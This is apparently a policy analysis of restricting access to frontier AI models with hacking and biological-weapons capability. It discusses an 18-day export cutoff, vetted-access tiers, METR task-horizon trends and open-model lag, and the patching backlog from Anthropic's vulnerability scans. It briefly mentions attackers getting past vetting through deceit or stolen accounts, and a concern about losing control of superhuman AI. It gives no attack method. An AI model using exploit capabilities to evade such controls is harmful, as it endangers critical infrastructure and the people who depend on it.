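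Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that the improvised process could also make the government less informed. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its next model might hesitate to report it if doing so is likely to bring a sudden ban under unclear rules. Amazon's warning contributed to this ban, and the next company to find a weakness may take that into account. Clear standards would reduce the problem, but officials would need staff who could test models quickly enough to apply them.

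The controls lasted 18 days, too short to show whether they could hold back a foreign rival. No developer could have built a comparable model in that time, with or without access to Fable 5. A criminal who wanted to use Fable 5 could wait for the controls to end, and the order did not affect models from other companies. The episode also offers little evidence about theft, because Anthropic held the weights throughout.

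A longer ban might have had different effects. Anthropic would have had time to verify nationality and let Americans back in, which would have made the control more targeted. Foreign customers would also have had more reason to leave. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch" and called for European alternatives. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, advertised a system that switches between models when one becomes restricted, promising advanced AI "without the risk of export controls". The advertisement does not show that many customers switched, but its reasoning is similar to the argument about Chinese chips, that an unreliable supplier creates demand for a substitute.

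### Vetted access since September

Both companies still reserve their strongest hacking capabilities for selected users. On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields like cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That month OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" on its cybersecurity scale. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI gave the full hacking capabilities only to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak.

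On 6 October Anthropic replaced its single list of partners with three levels of access that qualifying security teams can apply for. Every level includes Mythos 5.1 and other leading models, with fewer requests blocked than for the public. Members of Project Glasswing move to a level called Specialized Access. The change addresses the complaint that the first programme excluded most defenders. It also makes the control depend more on vetting, because an attacker who deceives Anthropic or steals an approved customer's account could get the same access.

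Vetted customers may also get only a modest advantage. In the Vals experiment on simulated company networks, an open-weight DeepSeek model came within about eight percentage points of OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak. It fell further behind in the harder scenario, so restricting access still denied attackers some capability against difficult targets.

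## Does faster progress make controls expire sooner?

Anthropic's lead in building Chrome exploits lasted about three months over OpenAI and about four over Z.ai. AI was improving quickly at the time, but whether that explains the short leads depends on whose pace is meant. It could be how fast the leading developers improve, how fast followers catch up, or how fast governments revise their rules. Only the followers' pace directly determines how long a capability stays exclusive. If followers always need five months to match a new capability, a control on it can last five months, whether the leaders improve slowly or quickly. The leaders' pace determines how far ahead they are during those months and how soon a rule written for today's models stops describing the best ones.

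### How fast the leaders improve

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's task horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate against these times and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it works alone. Models usually finish much faster than people.

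METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled every 196 days counting from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. AISI used METR's results for an 80% success rate to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Four months is a reasonable round figure for the recent doubling time on tasks of this kind.

The horizon of any single model is much less certain. In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from under two hours to over 20 hours. A larger set of tasks raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes and narrowed the range, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

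The doubling time is less sensitive to such errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, points out that AI models find tasks that take people 30 minutes hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, so increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models made most of that easier progress in 2024 and early 2025, which may have made growth since 2024 look faster than it was.

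AISI has also shortened its estimate of how long it takes for the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability to double. Its estimate was 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, with the later figure based on progress since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI does not know whether they began a faster one. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so those tasks cannot measure the limit of its ability.

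Results from ordinary work are less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That is fast growth, but the agents still failed about half of these tasks when models had already reached the 16-hour limit of METR's tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that abilities in real work are growing far more slowly than METR's chart suggests. METR has also added less tidy tasks to its tests, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A four-month doubling therefore describes well-defined tasks with checkable answers, which include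 much of hacking, since an attack either works or fails.

### The same lag, a larger gap

If the leader's horizon doubles every *d* months, a follower who is *L* months behind has 2^(−*L*/*d*) of the leader's horizon. If it doubles every four months, a follower four months behind has half the leader's horizon, and one seven months behind has 30%. When the leader can manage 16-hour tasks, the first follower can manage eight-hour tasks and the second can manage tasks of just under five hours. The table shows the same calculation for other growth rates.

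| Leader's horizon doubles every | Follower 4 months behind | Follower 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI's estimate of November 2025) | 71% | 55% |
| 4.7 months (AISI's estimate of February 2026) | 55% | 36% |
| 4 months | 50% | 30% |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 39% | 19% |

The hacking study that put open models 5.7 months behind also found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder. That lag equals one doubling, so the best open model had about half the leading model's horizon.

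Faster progress can therefore make a control more valuable. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, as the United States did in the Cold War, gets a bigger advantage from each month its rival lags behind. The larger gap is less useful against a criminal who needs one particular skill. If a model with an eight-hour horizon can break into a hospital's network, the existence of a model with a 16-hour horizon helps the hospital only if its defenders can use it. Faster progress also lets followers acquire more new capabilities each year, even if the lag for each one stays the same.

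These calculations assume that the lag in months stays the same when the leaders speed up. Followers might instead stay a fixed distance behind in capability. A follower who always had half the leader's horizon would be eight months behind when the horizon doubled every eight months, but four months behind when it doubled every four. In that case, faster progress would make controls expire sooner.

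AISI's results are compatible with either pattern. Open-weight models' lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. If the doubling time of the leaders' horizon fell from 8 months to 4.7 over the same period, the open models went from 42–59% of the leaders' horizon to 36–55%, so the relative gap hardly changed. But AISI's 4.7-month estimate also covers most of 2025. If that rate applied throughout, the open models rose from 23–41% of the leaders' horizon to 36–55%, so they were catching up.

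*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the fixed distance. It divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed models of each. In the era of models that reason in steps, open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview. In the era of models that act as agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. Over the same two eras, the average time between leading closed releases fell from 120 days to 51. Open models caught up in fewer months, but closed developers released three or four leading models in that time instead of two. A count of releases is only a rough measure of progress, because some new models are much bigger improvements than others.

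These figures are also hard to use for predicting how long a control will last. Published lags measure how long ago the leader was at the followers' current level, but the life of a control depends on how long followers will take to reach the leader's current level. In July, scaling01 (2026) estimated both lags for general ability in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Looking back, Kimi K3 was about four to five months behind. Looking forward, the trend of Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score 11 months after its announcement, or about nine months after if Moonshot or Z.ai kept to its own faster trend. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building Chrome exploits after little more than four months, so a forecast for general ability can be far too long for a single dangerous skill.

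### AI that speeds up AI research

The lag could change if AI models help build their successors. From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal data and interview its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers, so it evidently thinks that keeping its methods secret still protects its lead.

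Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that number very uncertain. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, and a measure based on easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement.

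Suppose a leader doubles its pace while a follower four months behind continues at the old one. After a year, the follower is where the leader was eight months earlier, and it will need another 16 months to reach the leader's current level. Now suppose the speedup depends only on how good a developer's own models are. The follower then speeds up too, four months after the leader did. The lag stays at four months, but the leader now makes twice as much progress in that time.

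Unreleased models could produce the first outcome, because followers cannot use them for research or train on their answers. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic had three internal models better than any available to the public. The analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration appears only when these models are counted. Comparisons of public models would not show such a widening lead.

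AI assistance also uses a lot of computing power. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. OpenAI does not pay those prices for its own models, but a company short of chips could not give its researchers this much help even if its models were equally good.

There is less evidence that AI assistance helps followers. scaling01 reports that Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, which lets researchers test ideas faster and more cheaply. Anyone with enough hardware can use Kimi K3 this way. Followers can also use the public versions of closed models unless the developer blocks them. But METR's findings at Anthropic cannot show how much faster Moonshot or Z.ai has become, and the leaders have better private models and more computing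 power, so a longer lag is more likely.

### Scarce computing power and open release

A shortage of chips should already have lengthened the lag. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Most of a developer's computing goes on experiments, so the shortage hampers research as well as the final training run. Epoch AI thinks distillation may cut the computing a follower needs severalfold, though probably less than tenfold. Even a company that understood a rival's published method on the day of release might need three months for a new training run, though further training of an old model can be quicker, as it was for GLM-5.3.

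Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls it surprising that closed models' advantage in computing power had not widened their lead. It still expects the American closed developers to pull ahead, partly because they can train on data from paying customers who use their agents for real work. *How far behind are open models?*, however, compares results on 17 tests and finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has widened since. It estimates that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

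That appears to contradict Cloutier and colleagues, who found that open models were catching up faster in each era. They chose tests to suit each era and measured how quickly open models matched that era's first leading models, while the other analysis follows every score that an open model reaches. Developers can also train for public tests, as Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge, so the private results are better evidence about general ability, though both analyses have little data. Over a longer period, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. There is no clear sign that faster progress has steadily shortened the lag.

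The public can use a follower's model only if its developer also decides to publish the weights. Baidu began to release open models after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has moved towards closed ones. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising money, possibly before the end of 2026, and expects this to affect their models three to nine months later. If they stopped publishing, the lag would jump for everyone without a model of their own, even though the Chinese companies were no further behind. One company that kept publishing could prevent most of that jump.

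### Rules that last 18 months

Faster progress weakens a fixed rule more predictably. A task horizon that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold (2^4.5) in 18 months, while a quantity that doubles every 18 months only doubles. Suppose a government requires a licence for any model with a horizon above two hours, when only the best models exceed that limit. Eighteen months later, at the four-month doubling rate, the leading models have horizons of about 45 hours, and a
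 follower seven months behind has a model with a horizon of about 13. The rule now covers nearly every serious developer, including those who publish their weights, and no longer singles out the most advanced models.

The American limits on computer exports rose at close to the slower rate, with the civilian limit doubling about every 15 months. However, a chip that is twice as fast performs twice as many operations, while a model with twice the task horizon is not twice as dangerous, and some doublings of the horizon are easier than others. The comparison shows how quickly the number in a rule can go out of date, but it doesn't measure how quickly the danger grows.

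### Ways to keep a rule current

Lawmakers can schedule reviews, but a horizon that doubles every four months would still grow eightfold between annual reviews. Scheduling a review also doesn't guarantee a decision. The Stanford researchers behind the 7,000-MTOPS limit advised a new analysis at least every year, but the government left the limit unchanged for three and a half years. Congress then added a six-month wait before the notification level could rise, long enough for such a horizon to grow almost threefold. A law could force a decision by making a limit lapse unless officials renew it, but a useful control might then end through neglect.

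Delegated updating lets an agency change a threshold without a new law. It is the fastest of these methods, and BIS has used it to rewrite the chip rules repeatedly since 2022, but BIS still needed a year to respond to chips that Nvidia had redesigned in about a month. The European Commission has a similar power over the AI Act's threshold but had not committed to using it by April 2026. Agencies can also loosen rules quickly, as the H20 policy changes showed, and companies find it hard to plan around quick changes in either direction.

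A threshold can also move with the frontier, for example by covering any model with at least half the leader's horizon. Such a rule doesn't need revising, and it suits a government that wants to watch the newest models or keep a rival one generation behind. It works poorly against a fixed danger, because if horizons double every four months, the world's best model would fall below the threshold after four months even though it could still build the same attacks. Regulators would also need to know about models the leaders have not released.

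Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold based on the pace of progress. As 80,000 Hours describes it, the company plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer internal monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years' progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached that point. After METR's 11-week study inside Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that it looked as if the company had. Since the answer was still open to dispute after that study, a regulator with less access would struggle to enforce such a rule.

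Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself. A regulator could require safeguards for any model that can take over a simulated company network, however little computing its developer used. But tests also go out of date. METR introduced its larger set of tasks on 29 January 2026 and by 8 May was warning about the set's upper limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Results also depend on how many tokens the tester lets the model process. In the hacking study that The Decoder describes, GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. Whether a model exceeds a legal limit could therefore depend on the token budget.

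A law that named one test would therefore become outdated about as easily as one that named a chip speed. A more durable law would describe the dangerous ability, such as taking over a defended network without human help, and let a testing institute choose the tasks and the budget. This would give the institute broad discretion, and companies would want a way to challenge its findings.

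## Is the delay long enough to be useful?

Even a rule that officials keep up to date only delays a capability's spread. Sastry and colleagues expect better chips and algorithms to weaken many of the controls on computing power, until people can reach many dangerous capabilities on hardware too ordinary to regulate. If so, a control mainly affects when a capability spreads and who has it first, and its value depends on what people do with the time. Sastry and colleagues want society to use the large, regulated computers to develop defences against whatever will later run on unregulated ones.

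### Preparing for the spread

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, in which defenders can prepare. She argues that because an advance becomes cheaper to copy, a rule against one fixed danger, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people every year.

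Toner asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear bomb took less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch a few large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

She still thinks restriction is useful. Developers lengthen the buffer when they keep their newest models private for a while, and she supports limited measures to lengthen it further. Forecasting also lengthens it, because defenders who know a capability is coming can start work before it arrives. She would use the time to train the operators of power and water systems, build the newest AI abilities into ordinary security software, and plan how to recover from a large attack. She offers these ideas as a sketch, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

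Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, take the spread of the capability as given and sort such measures into avoidance, defence and remedy, by when they interrupt the harm. For an attack on a power grid, avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example through agreements to track and prosecute attackers. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by repairing flaws in the grid's software. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, with backup generators for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid. Someone has to identify each risk early, choose a response, carry it out and check that it works. This can be slow even when the danger is well known. Effective measures against smoking, for example, took decades.

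Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that restricting access can provide a delay of a few months at most, so governments should concentrate on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved their operating systems and tested programs automatically, and access to computers was not restricted in response. For years, automatic tools that anyone can download have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders had the advantage in using these tools because they could see more of the systems under test than attackers could. The transition was rough, though, and at one point 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

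The essay also considers the drawbacks of strict control. It calls a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The order that cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026 did all three. By this standard, chip export controls are modest. But a government that wanted to keep dangerous AI from every criminal would have to restrict open-weight models and even access to closed ones. The next powerful technology would then lead to demands for similar powers.

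Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected resilience. Building it requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict one company. This neglect is also a problem for their proposal, because a government that is bad at preparing will waste whatever time it has.

### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states permanently, as governments have tried to do with nuclear material. They would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence naming the recipient, and inspectors would check that the recipient still had the chips. The chips would report their approximate location and stop working without regular authorisation. Developers would protect model weights from terrorists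 and from their own staff, but would not have to keep out a superpower's spies, because that could take years and drive away foreign researchers. Safeguards in the models would block malicious requests.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage in the two fields that matter most, biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An engineered virus multiplies while scientists are still looking for a treatment, and many viruses have no cure. Operators of critical infrastructure leave known software flaws unpatched for years or decades, because a plant cannot stop running or the company that wrote the software has closed. Giving everyone the same AI would therefore help attackers more than defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely where defenders have the advantage.

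Their nuclear comparison has a weakness that Sastry and colleagues had already identified. A government that obtains a bomb design still has to produce the fissile material, but a person who downloads a model's weights can skip training, the most expensive step. Chip controls can limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, as Toner accepts, but they cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

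The plan also needs the great powers to cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. China has the same reasons as America to fear terrorists. But the Chinese government did not prevent Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3's weights, so this common interest has not yet led the two countries to adopt the same rule.

The two camps sometimes disagree less than they seem to. When Toner presses advocates of nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two before open release, so that defenders can prepare. The camps disagree more deeply about dangers for which an adequate defence may never be ready.

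### The defender's-time test

A delay helps most if defenders finish their work before it ends. Suppose a capability spreads *L* months after it first appears, defenders have *W* months' warning before it appears, and their work takes *D* months. If the work can begin on a forecast, as installing backup generators can, defenders finish in time when *D* ≤ *W* + *L*. Other work, such as searching a program for the flaws that a new model can find, requires the model itself. Warning helps less with this work, and defenders may have to wait *A* months for access, so they finish in time when *A* + *D* ≤ *L*.

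If the lag is five months and a hospital gets three months' warning, it has eight months to install generators. If the hospital's software vendor has to wait two months for access to the model, the vendor has only three months to find and fix the flaws.

The delay can be useful even if defenders don't finish their work before it ends. A hospital that has updated its software is safer even if others have not, although attackers will then look for hospitals that are still vulnerable.

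### How many flaws did defenders fix?

The best evidence on software comes from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic and selected organisations began using in April 2026 to search for flaws. They had about 20 weeks before Z.ai published the weights of a similarly capable model.

That is plenty of time to deal with one flaw. Suppose Anthropic found a flaw on 7 April and reported it two weeks later. According to Anthropic, a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Researchers usually publish the details about 45 days after the fix, so that users can update first. The process would end on 19 June, more than two months before Z.ai's release. But the average probably understates how long fixes take, because it can only include flaws that somebody had already fixed.

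The number of flaws made it hard to fix them quickly. By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. People then had to reproduce each flaw, look for an existing fix and write a report. They had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed 1,587 as real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Maintainers had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic had yet to report another 827, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

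By the same date, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws of every severity reported to them, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Later totals come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security company VulnCheck.

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Marked as fixed | Source |
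|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 | Anthropic; Coopersmith |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 | VulnCheck |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 | VulnCheck |

Recorded fixes slowed from about one a day over the summer to one every four days in the autumn, while the list of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000. VulnCheck calls the result "a staggering failure". But nobody had told maintainers about most of the 37,966 possible flaws, so 217 out of 37,966 doesn't show what share they failed to fix.

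A fairer figure is the share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed, which was about 4%, calculated from the counts in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic's public list had 7,349 entries in November, of which 5,276 were neither duplicates nor withdrawn. Anthropic had reported all but 193 of those, or 5,083 flaws.

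Even 4% is probably too low. VulnCheck itself found 442 public vulnerability records that credit Anthropic, twice the number of listed fixes, and Anthropic updates its list only occasionally. Also, some of the 5,083 reports were wrong. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

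Companies that control their own code do not have to wait for volunteers, and they made repairs much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Business customers using Claude Security, an Anthropic scanning tool, fixed more than 2,100 in three weeks. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's list also omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly in their own products, so the list covers the slower part of the work.

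The 20 weeks were therefore long enough to fix many flaws in browsers and other well-staffed products, but too short for much of the open-source software those products rely on. A fix protects nobody until users install it. Firefox users can get a new version quickly, but a water plant that runs software from a defunct company may never receive one. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports a warning from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, that companies' routines for installing updates "were not built for this environment".

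The consequences have so far been mild. By 9 November, VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 recorded flaws, which it takes as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. That may be right, but attackers had been able to download a comparable model for only about ten weeks. The publicly recorded flaws are also the ones defenders know about, so the thousands still awaiting repair are a better measure of what attackers could find.

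### Did the restriction keep defenders out?

Restricting a model also denies it to people who would use it for protection, as Project Glasswing did to most defenders. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that such programmes do too little to help poorly defended systems, including those of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.

The record of repairs suggests that maintainers' capacity limited repairs more than access to Mythos Preview did. Open-source maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, and a wider release would have brought them more. The 2,100 repairs made with Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic already sold to the public. Paying maintainers or lending them engineers would probably have reduced the backlog more than giving them Mythos Preview.

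The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denying that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, the excluded defenders lost little, but attackers could already find flaws just as well with other models. The restriction would then have mainly delayed attackers in building working attacks, where the evidence for the model's lead was stronger.

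The objection is strongest for an organisation that had its own code and engineers but was not on the access list. It could have acted on the findings at once, so each month without access shortened its buffer by a month. A developer that wants to use a short lag well should give such organisations access first.

### Biological weapons

Defences against disease take longer. In December 2020, British regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccine to have passed large trials, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating half the world's people took roughly another year. A lag of four to seven months is too short even to develop and approve a vaccine that quickly. Most vaccines also work against only one disease, and defenders would not know in advance which disease a terrorist would use.

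Defenders can instead prepare measures that do not depend on knowing the disease. Toner suggests drugs that work against many viruses, factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine, better outbreak detection, and stocks of protective equipment. A government can buy masks within months, but it also has to maintain the stock. The United States used much of its national supply in the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced it when COVID-19 arrived in 2020.

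Screening aims to stop an attack earlier. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The technical work is fairly quick, but rulemaking has been slow. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and moved to make screening a condition of federal research money only in 2023, through President Biden's executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. Screening also works poorly if only some companies do it, because a customer refused by one company can try another.

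In biology, the delay is therefore too short if defenders wait until a dangerous model exists. Starting early helps more in biology than in software, because most of the defensive work does not need the model. In 2025 Toner judged that the buffer for known diseases had already begun, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. By December 2026, at least a year of that buffer had passed.

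Defenders get further time when attackers need more than access to a model. A hacker can use a new model the day it becomes available, but someone making a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan propose making this process harder now by tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would also work against an attacker who used no AI. Nobody knows how many months the need for materials, equipment and skill adds, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to shorten that time by giving step-by-step guidance on design, materials and dispersal.

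The case for restriction is stronger here than in software, because a pandemic could kill millions before any treatment was ready. But a restriction lasting a few months is much less useful if nobody has started on the factories and the screening. Restriction also hinders medicine. Bernardi and colleagues note that a model that refuses all advanced questions about viruses is less useful to students and to scientists who fight disease. Vetting biologists, as developers already vet security teams, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

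### Could governments buy more time?

The buffer may be shorter than defenders expect. Toner worries that a new technique could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Several dangers could also arrive at once and need attention from the same engineers and officials. If that happened within a few years, amid economic and political upheaval, she would be pessimistic about humanity's chances. Kapoor and Narayanan see the same risk as a reason not to depend on restricting access, since a breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the restrictions, but repaired software and stockpiled masks would still be in place.

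In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose halting frontier AI development instead. Governments would first build the means to enforce a halt everywhere, then keep it in place until developers can justify continuing, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extinction risk from AI, doubt that defences can keep up, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. They worry more that people will lose control of AI systems that surpass human abilities, and Toner agrees that her argument for adaptation does not cover that danger.

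Such a halt would have to restrict research as well as chips. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), researchers developed about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. If research continued on such machines, better methods would gradually make up for the missing chips. Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce restrictions on research, including rewards for whistleblowers, international search warrants, undercover operations, polygraph tests and monitoring software on researchers' computers. He guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

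A halt would let defenders work against a threat that had nearly stopped growing, so even slow defences such as vaccine factories might be ready in time. It would not recall models that anyone can already download. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt is unrealistic, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Scher's list is partly an answer to that suspicion, though he says that some of the measures are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

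The powers needed for a long delay are themselves dangerous. A government that can search laboratories, question researchers and switch off chips could use those powers against its critics, and large companies could try to turn them against competitors. Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve the riskiest training runs. This would stop a reckless developer from acting alone, but would also let each party block useful work.

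They recommend that any control over computing leave consumer hardware alone and apply only to harms too serious to put right afterwards. Officials should review the control at least once a year, and courts should be able to overrule them. Such a control will be temporary, because some dangerous models will eventually run on consumer hardware.
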